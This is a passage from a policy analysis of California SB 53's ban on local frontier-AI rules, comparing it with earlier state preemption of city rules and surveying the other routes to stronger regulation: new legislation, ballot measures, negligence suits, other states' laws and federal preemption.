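Diller gives examples of local rules that states later adopted. In 1997, San Francisco became the first city to require its contractors to offer benefits to employees' same-sex partners. California adopted a similar law, for state contractors only, after the city's policy had been in place for seven years and four other local governments had copied it. By 2007, about twenty states had near-total bans on smoking in bars and restaurants, and most of them acted after cities had passed such bans with little harm to local businesses.

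Examples like these can mislead, because nobody collects the cases in which a city acted and the state then lost interest. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden 2006) looked for both a "snowball effect," in which local rules make a state rule more likely, and a "pressure valve effect," in which the people who most want a rule get one from their own city and stop asking the state.

They followed all 50 states from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each one first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and the sale of cigarettes outside their original packs. For each year a state still lacked one of these rules, they estimated how its chance of adopting it depended on the share of its residents already covered by a local rule of the same kind. They also accounted for neighboring states' laws, lobbying, the number of smokers and the state government's ideology.

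Across all states, local rules made no detectable difference. The result changed when Shipan and Volden separated legislatures by professionalism, measured by pay, staff and session length. Full-time legislators have the time and staff to study what cities have tried, and many hope to run for higher office, so they look for popular ideas. Part-time legislators are more likely to leave a subject to the cities that have dealt with it.

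Their estimates for restaurants vary widely with legislators' pay. As local coverage rose from none of the population to half, the yearly chance of a statewide rule fell from 4% to almost zero in a state that paid its legislators nothing. It stayed at about 2.5% in a state that paid $35,000 a year, and rose from less than 2% to more than 16% in a state that paid $70,000. California paid about $100,000, so its Legislature belongs with those that build on local rules.

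This is the best evidence that the ban on local rules makes stronger state rules less likely, but it is hard to turn into a figure for AI. The study measures local rules by the number of people they cover, and San Francisco has only about 2% of California's population. By the study's estimates for a $70,000 legislature, if local rules covered another 2% of people, a 2% annual chance of a state restaurant rule would rise to only about 2.2%. Population is probably the wrong measure for AI, though, because a San Francisco ordinance would apply at the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, so legislators would notice it.

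The study is also observational, and its controls may not fully rule out the possibility that cities and states both act because local voters dislike smoking. It covers only smoking, on which councils across the country had been passing rules for years.

State legislators can also learn from other states. In the same study, a state with four neighbors had 59% higher odds of adopting a rule for each additional neighbor that already had one. The ban on local rules doesn't prevent this kind of learning. Distance doesn't either, since New York's frontier AI law copies much of California's language. California legislators can study whatever New York City adopts, too. They lose only the examples that California cities might have set, although those would have tested a rule under California law and where the companies are based.

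Cities also learn from one another. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, found robust patterns of copying in smoking rules among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. The ban therefore prevents the first ordinance and any that other cities might have modeled on it.

### Lobbying in one capital

If only the state can make a rule, companies need to win only in Sacramento. Diller argues that businesses often do better there than in city halls. Large cities tend to be more liberal than their states, and council members need less campaign money, so well-funded lobbies have less influence over them. A state bill must also pass two chambers, which gives opponents more chances to stop it and makes a long campaign expensive for supporters.

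Businesses that operate in many places also tend to want one rule, whatever it requires. When New York City banned trans fats in restaurants, the fast-food chains objected to the cost of new ingredients and to selling french fries that tasted different in New York. The same preference would be stronger for a frontier developer, which normally sells one model to everyone.

But companies can defeat local rules too. Diller describes a Chicago ordinance that would have made Wal-Mart pay higher wages. The city council passed it, the mayor vetoed it at the company's urging, and the council fell one vote short of overriding him. San Francisco depends far more on AI companies than Chicago did on Wal-Mart, so a frontier developer's home city may be one of the harder places to regulate it.

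Advocates can also benefit when only the state may make rules. The three groups that sponsored SB 53 could put their few staff into one bill instead of following hundreds of councils. Advocates' strength at the state level seems to matter more generally. Shipan and Volden found that local limits on loose cigarette sales made a state law more likely only where health groups were among the state's ten most influential lobbies. Where health groups were not in the top twenty, extending local limits to another 10% of the population cut the odds of a state law by 56%. Jacobson, Wasserman and Raube (1993), in *The Politics of Antismoking Legislation*, studied six other states and blamed weak statewide smoking laws partly on a lack of leadership from medical and health organizations.

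By this reasoning, AI safety groups that won an ordinance in San Francisco would still have needed a strong presence in Sacramento. The ordinance would have strengthened their case there, but winning it would have used some of their time and money.

Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, describes another way lower-level rules produce higher-level ones. He writes about states and Congress, but the mechanism should work for cities and states. Legislators like to avoid controversy. If a lower government regulates an industry, the industry asks the higher one for a uniform law, and legislators then have to debate the subject in public. Hills thinks companies should have to ask for preemption, because they have steadier reasons to seek it than their opponents have to resist it.

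SB 53 already protects developers from local rules about catastrophic risk, so a strict ordinance can't push them to ask for a state standard. Shipan and Volden point out that restaurant owners under a local smoking ban had a reason to want the same rule for their competitors in the next town. A developer in San Francisco won't have that reason to want a state audit requirement.

The events of 2026 are a reason not to give this argument too much weight. The Legislature passed two laws on AI auditing that year, and the Governor proposed much more, while the ban was in force and no California city had a rule of its own. The pressure to act came from the Hugging Face attack. Cities could matter more in years when nothing else keeps the subject on legislators' minds.

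### Conflicting rules, and harm that no city can contain

The strongest general reason to have one rule-maker is that several may contradict each other. If San Francisco required a developer to publish its test results for biological weapons and Los Angeles required it to keep them secret to prevent misuse, the developer could not obey both. A more likely problem is that a developer would have to spend money and its safety staff's time on several cities' audits of the same model.

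Nobody knows whether California cities would have produced such a patchwork, since none is known to have drafted a rule. *Fear of Proliferation* (Decker 2013) finds that courts deciding whether federal law overrides a state or local law often worry that upholding it will lead to many similar laws. That worry is about laws that don't exist yet and is easy to exaggerate, but it has some basis. *Tobacco War*, a history of California's tobacco politics, reports that the work of a small group of activists in the early 1970s eventually led to hundreds of local ordinances.

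The Legislature could have dealt with duplication without banning local rules. It could have let cities require audits as long as each city accepted audits done for the others, or capped the number of reports a developer must file. Either approach would have been more complicated to write than the single sentence in Section 5(f), and developers would still have been unsure what each city might ask for.

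Cities also have a poor record on matters where their policies can harm outsiders. Rich suburbs have used zoning to keep out poor people, and cities have cut taxes to take employers from their neighbors. Diller accepts much of this criticism but argues that many recent local policies are "good-faith" experiments, which try to solve a social problem and do little harm to people elsewhere. He wants courts to treat those more favorably. An audit ordinance would be made in good faith, but if it delayed a model's release, it would affect people far outside the city, so it fits his category only in part.

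His proposal would not protect such an ordinance from SB 53. It concerns what judges should presume when a legislature has not addressed local rules, and Section 5(f) addresses them explicitly.

Briffault's *The Challenge of the New Preemption* (2018) concludes that the legal system should protect some local self-government for problems that arise locally. Catastrophic risk from AI is a weak example of such a problem. A model could escape control in San Francisco and do its damage in Ohio, and San Franciscans have no better claim than Ohioans to decide how much of that risk is acceptable. This objection is weaker against the argument that local rules serve as experiments, since the state could learn something useful from a city's audit rule wherever the risk falls.

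*Hyper Preemption* (Scharff, 2018) distinguishes ordinary preemption, by which a state asserts control over a particular subject, from newer statutes that punish cities or their officials for adopting certain policies. SB 53 is ordinary preemption, because it covers one narrow subject and a council member who voted for a banned ordinance would face no penalty. Much of the recent alarm among scholars about state preemption of local law concerns harsher measures.

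### Would there have been a state law without the ban?

If the ban helped SB 53 become law, the fair comparison is between SB 53 with the ban and some chance of no state law at all. The Legislature passed the final bill by wide margins, so the ban probably didn't decide the votes. It could still have mattered to Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after that bill also passed easily. There is no public evidence on whether he would have signed SB 53 without the ban.

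Even a small increase in the chance that the governor would sign SB 53 could have been worth a lot, because the law binds every large frontier developer and no city was preparing anything comparable. If the ban raised that chance from 85% to 90%, for example, supporters would have given up local ordinances that might never have passed in exchange for a statewide law that was five percentage points more likely.

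They gained that once, however, and the loss recurs every year. With two cities at the invented 5% each, the ban removes about a 9% chance per year that a city acts when the state doesn't. That loss adds up over a decade and matters more as models become more dangerous. An expiry date would have limited it. California's two most recent cases, on soft drink taxes and building standards, both have one, but Section 5(f) doesn't.

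### Five cases from California

California has taken over regulation of other subjects on which cities had acted or were about to act. The table's first column shows the year of each state law.

| Subject | Did local rules come first? | What the state law did to them | Did the state strengthen its rule later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking at work (1994) | Yes | Replaced them in most enclosed workplaces | Yes, mainly in 2016 |
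| Predatory home loans (2001) | At about the same time | Left Oakland's ordinance void, as the state's highest court held in 2005 | Yes, in 2009, after the mortgage crash |
| Privacy of bank customers (2003) | Yes, from 2002 | Overrode all of them | Not substantially |
| Taxes on soft drinks (2018) | Yes, from 2014 | Kept existing taxes but barred new ones until 2031 | No; there is still no state tax |
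| Residential building standards (2025) | Yes | Kept existing rules but barred most new ones until June 2031 | Too early to tell |

In the two cases where the state strengthened its rule, it took 8 and 22 years, which is a long time in AI, where models change every few months. But these five cases can't show how fast the state would have moved if it had let cities make their own rules.

The minimum wage offers a rough comparison, because California lets cities set a higher minimum than the state's. San Francisco's voters approved a $15 minimum in 2014, and Los Angeles followed in 2015. The state adopted the same figure in 2016, to be phased in over several years. Local rules were not the only cause, since unions had also prepared a statewide ballot measure for $15.

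#### Smoking

Smoking is the best example for the view that local rules lead to strong state ones. Many California cities had banned smoking in most workplaces by the early 1990s. Padilla wrote in *President's Message*, his column as head of the League of California Cities, that these bans "paved the way" for AB 13, the 1994 state law against smoking in nearly all enclosed workplaces. The League represents cities, so he had a reason to give them credit, but the order of events supports him.

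The tobacco industry also wanted a single state rule, but a weak one. The Los Angeles Times article *Bill Preempting Local Smoking Bans Shelved* describes an industry-backed 1993 bill that would have voided the city of Los Angeles's smoking ban and let most business owners set their own policies. The bill's author dropped it when he couldn't find the votes. In November 1994 the tobacco companies tried again with a ballot measure, Proposition 188, which would have replaced local bans and AB 13 with looser statewide rules. About 70% of voters rejected it.

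Cities probably helped defeat both attempts, because by then many Californians had worked and eaten in places with smoking bans and knew what they stood to lose. No Californian has lived under a local AI audit rule, so residents have no such protection to lose.

When only the state may make rules, opponents also have only one law to weaken. After the 1994 vote, *Smells Like Smoke*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, warned that tobacco companies were looking for bills in Sacramento to which they could attach last-minute amendments gutting AB 13. The law survived. SB 53 faces the same danger, because a later Legislature could weaken it with one vote, with no local rules in place.

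While AB 13 was in the Legislature, health groups lobbied for local control because they feared a state law would override stronger ordinances. They were partly right. AB 13 let cities regulate the places it exempted, but its wording on local power was ambiguous, and councils afterwards passed fewer tobacco rules of every kind, including rules on sales to young people, which AB 13 didn't cover. Some councils may have thought the problem was solved. A city attorney today might likewise advise a council to avoid AI safety altogether, including the parts that Section 5(f) leaves open to local rules.

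The slowdown didn't last. Local governments could still regulate places the state law didn't reach, such as outdoor areas and apartment buildings, and from 2000 on they adopted hundreds of rules on them. Santa Clara County and San Francisco again moved ahead of the state when they raised the age for buying tobacco to 21, shortly before the state did so in 2016. That year the state also extended its workplace ban to e-cigarettes and to several kinds of workplace AB 13 had exempted.

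Smoking is easier for cities to regulate than frontier AI. Smoke harms people in the same room, any inspector can see a cigarette, and a restaurant can follow its city's rule without changing anything in the next town.

#### Predatory lending

Oakland adopted an ordinance against predatory home loans in October 2001, the same month the state enacted its own law. Oakland's was stricter. It covered more loans and required borrowers to see an independent counselor before taking out the riskiest ones. In *American Financial Services Assn. v. City of Oakland* (2005), a divided California Supreme Court held that the state law overrode the ordinance by implication.

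The Legislature tightened the rules on high-priced mortgages in 2009, after the housing market collapsed. Oakland's approach might have saved some of its residents from foreclosure, but it would not have prevented the crisis, because federal rules shielded many lenders from state and local law.

For critics of the ban on local rules, the most worrying precedent is California's treatment of predatory lending. The state blocked Oakland's stricter rule in favor of its own moderate one, which it strengthened only after the harm had occurred. But a bad loan harms a specific family in a specific city, and Oakland officials knew which neighborhoods the lenders were targeting. No city has comparable knowledge of a frontier model that it can't inspect.

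#### Bank customers' privacy

In 2002, after bills on the same subject had failed in the state legislature, several Bay Area governments, including Daly City and San Mateo and Contra Costa counties, restricted what banks could do with their customers' information. Bank of America and Wells Fargo sued, and in July 2003 a federal judge held that federal credit law overrode part of the ordinances.

The next month, the Legislature passed a statewide act that requires a bank to get a customer's consent before sharing personal information with unrelated companies. The act also overrides all local ordinances on the subject, including earlier ones. Those ordinances and the threat of a stricter statewide ballot measure seem to have helped move the banks toward a settlement. The Legislature has not substantially strengthened the act since, and federal courts later cut back its limits on sharing within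 a corporate group.

Defenders of SB 53's ban can cite this case because the state gave every Californian much of what a few places had tried to give their own residents, in exchange for preempting local rules. But the case also helps critics, since the state acted only after cities had put pressure on it with rules of their own, whereas SB 53 banned local rules before any city had acted.

Banks and frontier developers both serve customers everywhere from a central office. But a bank knows its customers' addresses, so it could apply one county's privacy rule to that county's residents. A developer can block a feature in one city, but it can't sensibly train a safer model for that city alone.

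#### Soft drink taxes

Berkeley's voters approved a tax on sugary drinks in 2014, and San Francisco, Oakland and Albany followed in 2016. The beverage industry then paid to put a measure on the 2018 ballot that would have made it harder for cities to raise taxes of any kind. Legislators agreed to bar new local taxes on soft drinks until 2031 if the industry withdrew the measure, but the four existing taxes stayed in place.

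The state has never adopted a tax of its own, so the freeze removed a local power without replacing it. SB 53 at least imposed duties on developers.

The freeze would also have cut off sales tax revenue to a charter city that defied it and won in court, which makes it more like the punitive laws that Scharff describes. An appeals court struck down that penalty in 2023, and Santa Cruz voters adopted a soft drink tax the following year. A charter city's taxes are much more clearly a local matter than the regulation of a developer's safety tests, so a similar challenge to Section 5(f) is unlikely to succeed.

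#### Building standards

Until 2025, California cities could set stricter building standards than the state's if local climate, geology or terrain made them reasonably necessary. AB 130 bars most changes to local standards for homes from October 1, 2025 to June 1, 2031. *California's Summer Blockbuster, Continued!* (Maclean, Yarkin and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's alert, lists exceptions for wildfire protection, emergencies and a few other purposes. AB 130 also restricts new residential standards from state agencies over the same period, which makes stricter rules hard to adopt at either level.

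The freeze began as a separate bill, AB 306, which stalled in the Senate. Its sponsors then moved the text into a 212-page budget bill, according to *AB 306 Provisions Signed by Governor Newsom via State Budget Process* (2025), a statement from CALBO, the association of the state's building officials. The building officials and environmental groups had fought the bill and lost. SB 53's ban met no similar opposition because no city had a frontier AI rule to defend.

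Len Materman, who runs a sea-level rise agency in San Mateo County, told the San Mateo Daily Journal that under the freeze, cities would have to approve new housing without the tools to protect it from flooding. Jeremy Levine of a local housing group answered that developers need consistency, and that new apartments under the current code are already far greener than older buildings. If consistency leads to more construction, the freeze could do more for the environment than a stricter code that discourages building.

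That trade-off has a counterpart in AI only for people who think faster releases bring large benefits. A city also knows things about its floodplain that the state doesn't, and it inspects every building, but it has no such advantage in judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

AB 130 left cities three months to act before its freeze began. CALBO reported that many were working on stricter standards and would have to finish them by September 30. SB 53 gave cities no such window, because its ban applies from a date before the clause was added to the bill.

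## Which ways to stronger rules remain open in California?

The ban on local rules in Section 5(f) binds only cities, counties and local agencies, so others besides the state Legislature can still strengthen the rules. California voters can pass a statewide law themselves, judges and juries can demand more care from developers, and other states can regulate companies based in San Francisco.

SB 53 gives no state agency power to raise the requirements. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature. The Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations only to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's. The amendments that added the ban on local rules also removed the Attorney General's wider power.

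The Governor can't impose stronger rules on AI companies by executive order, since an order directs state agencies and can't give private companies duties that no statute contains. An order can save time, though. According to the Governor of California, an order in September 2026 convened the experts behind the November recommendations and told agencies to speed up work on two new laws on AI auditing. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom planned another order for December, so that agencies could start preparing for AI safety bills before the Legislature passed them.

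### The Legislature

Both auditing laws date from September 9, 2026. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 1, 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the agency designates as expert in assessing AI risks. These auditors may take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result.

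AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without registering with the same agency. Registered auditors generally may not review their own work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the company in the matter under audit. Their reports must describe any gaps in the auditors' evidence or access.

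Neither law gives frontier developers a new duty on catastrophic risk. Under section 8898.4 of SB 813, no company has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California, and AB 1405's duties apply to auditors.

The two laws also define a covered audit narrowly, as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether OpenAI follows its own frontier AI framework would probably count, since SB 53 requires it to. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon might not count unless the framework promises such a test.

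Neither law adds a ban on local rules or repeals the one in SB 53. SB 813 mentions local agencies only as bodies the state may consult. A city that requires safety audits for the AI it buys could still choose to accept only audits by state-designated verifiers.

SB 813 began as a bill about occupational therapists' records, before legislators replaced the text. An earlier version of its AI provisions was more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the digest of each version and shows how those provisions changed.

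| Version of SB 813 | Who would oversee the verifiers | Effect on lawsuits over harm |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version | Attorney General | Certification of a model gives its developer a defence to liability |
| Revised version | Attorney General | Certification creates a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person can rebut |
| Later versions | A new AI Standards and Safety Commission | Presumption removed |
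| Final law | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

The commission would have developed standards for auditors to apply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed a draft in which audits could include an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has no commission and asks the agency only to convene working groups that help identify standards. The bill lost its closest thing to a safety regulator, but it also lost a legal protection that would have made developers harder to sue.

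Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step and that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". The other AI laws of 2026 did little about catastrophic risk. The law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* lists SB 813 and AB 1405 under audits and oversight, alongside changes to an older law on the transparency of AI-generated content.

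#### What could pass in 2027

Every bill that had not passed by November 30, 2026 died with the two-year session, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). The new Legislature meets briefly on December 7, then recesses until January 4, 2027, the day Xavier Becerra becomes governor. Wiener, who wrote two frontier AI bills, won a seat in Congress in November and won't be in the new Legislature to write another.

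Newsom said on December 1 that four other legislators had drafted bills based on his recommendations, though he didn't name them. Wolffe reports that Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

Under SB 813, the developer still decides whether to hire a verifier and which one. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters. The Governor's experts recommend that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, which would give the state more control over audits. An auditor assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about displeasing the company it audits.

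The experts also propose a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, but they don't want the state to use it yet. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes this part of their report and argues for an immediate cap, because by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. The experts' version depends on officials seeing the danger in time. Their proposal that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research would help officials do that.

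During the campaign, Becerra wouldn't commit to Newsom's guidelines, according to the headline of CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). But after winning, he promised to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. He didn't include a cap on self-improvement, so that part of the report is probably the least likely to pass soon.

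#### How long a new law takes, and who can stop it

An ordinary bill introduced in January 2027 would probably reach the Governor by September and take effect on January 1, 2028. The Legislature can make a law effective at once if two-thirds of each house agree that it is urgent. Newsom would have preferred a special session, which he said would let the new rules take effect immediately. That would require the same two-thirds vote, because a law passed in a special session otherwise takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. He estimates in KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) that leaving AI rules to his successor will delay them by five or six months.

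The agency would then need time to write standards and license auditors. SB 813 allowed more than a year just to set the criteria for verifiers. An audit requirement that passed in 2027 might not have much effect until 2028 or 2029. That would still be earlier than 2030, when the audits that legislators removed from SB 53 would have started.

A committee, either house or the Governor can stop a bill. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote, but it hasn't done so for more than forty years, and it let Newsom's veto of SB 1047 stand.

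Walters (2026), in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA*, points out that California's hopes of closing its budget deficit depend heavily on taxing people who have grown rich from AI stocks. The Legislature's budget analyst, Gabe Petek, warned that a crash would bring severe shortfalls. Legislators who think strict rules would drive away AI companies or lower their value therefore have a fiscal reason to go slowly. This argument is stronger against a cap on development than against audits, which cost little compared with the companies' revenue.

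Walters cites an NBC poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll doesn't show how many voters want rules on catastrophic risk, because the question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of the power and water they use.

Some developers may not fight an audit law very hard. Tino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group in 2025 and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report for advancing the debate on independent evaluation. Some stronger state law seems more likely than not in 2027, since the governor is sympathetic, bills have been drafted and the industry is divided. None of the recommendations CalMatters lists would give cities any power back.

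### A statewide ballot measure

Californians can pass a statute by statewide ballot measure, without the Legislature or the Governor. Section 5(f) would override a city's ballot measure on the same subject, but it does not apply to a statewide measure, which could also repeal Section 5(f).

The proponents of a measure send its text to the Attorney General with a $2,000 fee. State analysts estimate what the measure would cost, the Attorney General writes a title and summary, and the campaign then has 180 days to collect signatures. A statute needs signatures from registered voters equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or 546,651 signatures for the 2026 ballot. A constitutional amendment needs 8%. The numbers for 2028 will depend on how many people voted for governor in November 2026.

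Campaigns usually pay people to gather signatures, and they collect many more than required because some are invalid. At an illustrative $10 for each required signature, meeting the 2026 requirement would have cost about $5.5 million, not including advertising.

Ballot initiatives normally appear only on the November ballot in even-numbered years, and they must qualify 131 days before the vote. Unless the Governor calls a special election, the next vote is in November 2028, with a qualification deadline in late June. An initiative is therefore nearly two years away from becoming law, much slower than a bill. But the threat of an initiative can lead the Legislature to pass a law sooner.

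#### The privacy act and Proposition 24

California's 2018 privacy act came from the threat of a ballot measure. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent more than $3 million on a statewide privacy measure, and his campaign submitted more than 600,000 signatures. He offered to withdraw the measure if the Legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28, the deadline for the ballot. Legislators drafted a bill and passed it unanimously in about a week, and the governor signed it on the day of the deadline.

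The technology companies disliked the bill, but they had a reason to prefer it to a ballot measure. The Legislature can amend its own statutes at any time, so a company that loses there can lobby for changes the following year. But the Legislature can change a voter-approved statute only as the measure allows or with the voters' approval.

Companies lobbied for changes, and Mactaggart returned with Proposition 24, which voters approved in November 2020 with about 56% of the vote. The measure strengthened the act and created an agency to write and enforce regulations. It also let the Legislature amend the law only in ways that further its purpose, which makes the law hard to weaken. The act's ban on local privacy rules stayed in place.

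Industries can use the same threat. The beverage companies' 2018 deal, which stopped cities from adopting new soft drink taxes, relied on the same June deadline as Mactaggart's. A frontier developer could pay for a measure with weak duties and a broader ban on local rules, then offer to withdraw it in exchange for a law it preferred.

#### An AI measure proposed for 2026

One proposal would have gone much further than SB 53 or Newsom's recommendations. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a seven-member California AI Safety Commission that would have reviewed each frontier company's safety plans and certified them every year. The commission could have delayed an increase in a system's capabilities in limited circumstances, issued emergency orders, and fined a company up to 20% of its California revenue for some violations. Certain willful violations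 could have led to two to six years in prison.

The measure evidently didn't become law, since in November 2026 the Governor was still recommending that the state acquire emergency powers the measure would have created. It shows how much proponents can include in a ballot measure when they don't have to bargain with legislators.

It also shows a risk of skipping that bargaining. Unlike SB 53, the measure would have covered only companies with substantial AI research in California, so a company might have escaped it by moving its research elsewhere. The analysts noted that companies might change their research or investment decisions in response, which would affect state and local tax revenue. Legislators can correct such a mistake the next year, but a ballot measure's proponents can't change the text once they start collecting signatures.

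Separately, on child safety, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had been preparing rival measures on children's use of chatbots. In January 2026 they agreed to support a single one. A developer that faces a popular measure can therefore support it and help write its terms.

The AI industry can also spend heavily against a ballot measure. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent roughly $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them keep treating drivers as contractors. AI developers could afford as much, or could put a milder measure on the same ballot. If two conflicting measures pass, the one with more votes prevails. Opponents can also ask a court to strike a measure down, for example because it covers more than one subject.

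A ballot measure on frontier AI therefore needs a rich backer and a simple message. It could be most useful to its supporters in late 2027 or early 2028, if a bill has stalled and the approaching deadline gives the Legislature a reason to act.

### Negligence law

Courts can raise requirements without a new statute. Under negligence law, a person who suffers injury or property damage can recover money from a company whose failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. The standard is what a reasonably careful company would have done in the same situation, and it can rise as safety methods improve.

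A court can find a company negligent even if its competitors were just as careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owner liable because radios were cheap and useful, and a whole industry can be less careful than it should be. By the same reasoning, a jury could find a frontier developer negligent for skipping an inexpensive safety test that no law required.

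#### Published frameworks as evidence

SB 53 doesn't let injured people sue for its penalties, but it makes developers publish documents that are useful in a negligence case. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider a police department's own safety rules as evidence of what careful driving required. A frontier AI framework could serve the same purpose. If a developer promised to test every model for its ability to attack computer networks, then released one without the test, an injured person could use the promise as evidence of negligence.

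Section 669 of California's Evidence Code could help the injured person more. Under it, courts presume that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute and so caused the kind of harm the statute aims to prevent, to someone the statute aims to protect. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that breaks its framework also violates the statute. The developer would reply that it wrote the broken rule itself. It would also object, as it would to a city attorney's unfair competition suit, that only the Attorney General may enforce SB 53. It is unclear which side would win.

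A drawback of using frameworks this way is that a company that makes detailed promises gives plaintiffs more to use against it than one that writes vaguely. Plaintiffs can partly overcome this by citing other companies' frameworks. If three developers describe a safeguard that a fourth doesn't use, their frameworks are some evidence that it was practical.

Audits under SB 813 would work similarly. Under section 8898.4, an audit that meets the state's standards would be relevant to a lawsuit over harm but wouldn't settle it. A good audit would help the developer, but one listing defects that the developer never fixed could badly damage its case.

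#### Limits of negligence lawsuits

Negligence law applies only after someone has suffered harm, and it doesn't compensate every kind of harm. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak couldn't recover in negligence for lost income that didn't result from injury to people or property. A company that lost customers because an AI agent disrupted someone else's servers would face the same limit.

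Misuse raises a different difficulty because the developer would blame the criminal who used its model. That defence can fail if the crime was foreseeable. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station ran a contest that sent teenagers racing to find a disc jockey, and one of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created a foreseeable danger. A developer that had warned publicly about the misuse that occurred would find it hard to argue that the crime was unforeseeable. It could be harder for the plaintiff to prove that the model made a real difference to the crime.

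Lawsuits are also slow. California gives plaintiffs up to five years to bring a case to trial, and appeals can take years more. A jury's verdict binds only the parties, so the standard changes for everyone only when an appeals court rules on it or when insurers and other developers react. Defendants can prevent an appeals court ruling by settling.

Damages deter the largest harms least, because a company can't pay more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is much the same whether an accident would cost ten times the company's value or a thousand times. So negligence law is better suited to a cyberattack on a hospital than to a loss of control that kills millions of people. The Legislature could also weaken negligence law by granting immunity, as the first AI version of SB 813 would partly have done.

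### Illinois and New York

Other states can also raise the requirements for developers based in California. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which SB 53 does not require. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with SB 53's 15 days. Penalties under the RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

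These laws reach the same handful of companies because those companies offer the same models across the country. OpenAI can't easily limit a safety audit to the practices that affect its customers in Chicago, so if the auditor finds a weakness in how the company tests a model, the finding applies to users everywhere. A company that must tell New York about an incident within three days gains little by taking the fifteen days that SB 53 allows to tell California.

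A stricter rule elsewhere could become enforceable in California. SB 53 requires a frontier AI framework to cover the use of outside assessors, so a developer that hires auditors to satisfy Illinois will probably describe them in its framework. SB 53 also requires the developer to follow its framework. If the developer skipped the audit, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty, even though no California law requires the audit. The developer could avoid this by describing its auditors in general terms, or by amending the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

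California gets less from the Illinois and New York laws than it would from its own. Its officials have no automatic right to see an audit or incident report that a company gives another state, and they can't decide who may act as an auditor. Either state could also weaken its law without California's consent. And if a company stopped offering a model in one of those states, it might no longer have to follow that state's rules for it.

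For now, Illinois has the audit requirement that California's Legislature removed from its own bill in 2025, and California officials cannot block it. The industry's main ways to stop it are to sue, claiming that it burdens interstate trade, or to seek a federal law that overrides it.

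## What would federal preemption change?

The effect of federal preemption would depend on whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor for state rules. A ceiling like the one in the main House bill of 2026 would stop California and its cities from adding to the state's rules on frontier developers. A floor would let the state set stricter rules than the federal ones, but cities still couldn't make their own rules on catastrophic risk, because SB 53's ban is state law and would stay in force. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither, no federal statute overrides SB 53, and news coverage of the campaign against state AI laws mentions no court ruling against SB 53.

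### What binds and what doesn't

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, but it has to come from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. A president's order to his staff or a proposal for legislation can't preempt state law. People who disagree about AI policy accept this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who spoke well of the White House's plan for a national standard, said in May 2026 that Congress is "where preemption authority ultimately lies", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made the same point against the administration for a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

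Congress first considered the bluntest form of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in Trump's 2025 spending package. A moratorium temporarily suspends the states' power and need not replace it with any federal rule, as the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, explains. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the measure, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, about two months before California legislators added the ban on local rules to SB 53. That autumn, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning Democrats, opposed putting similar language in the annual defense bill. That attempt also failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A later Congress could still pass such a measure.

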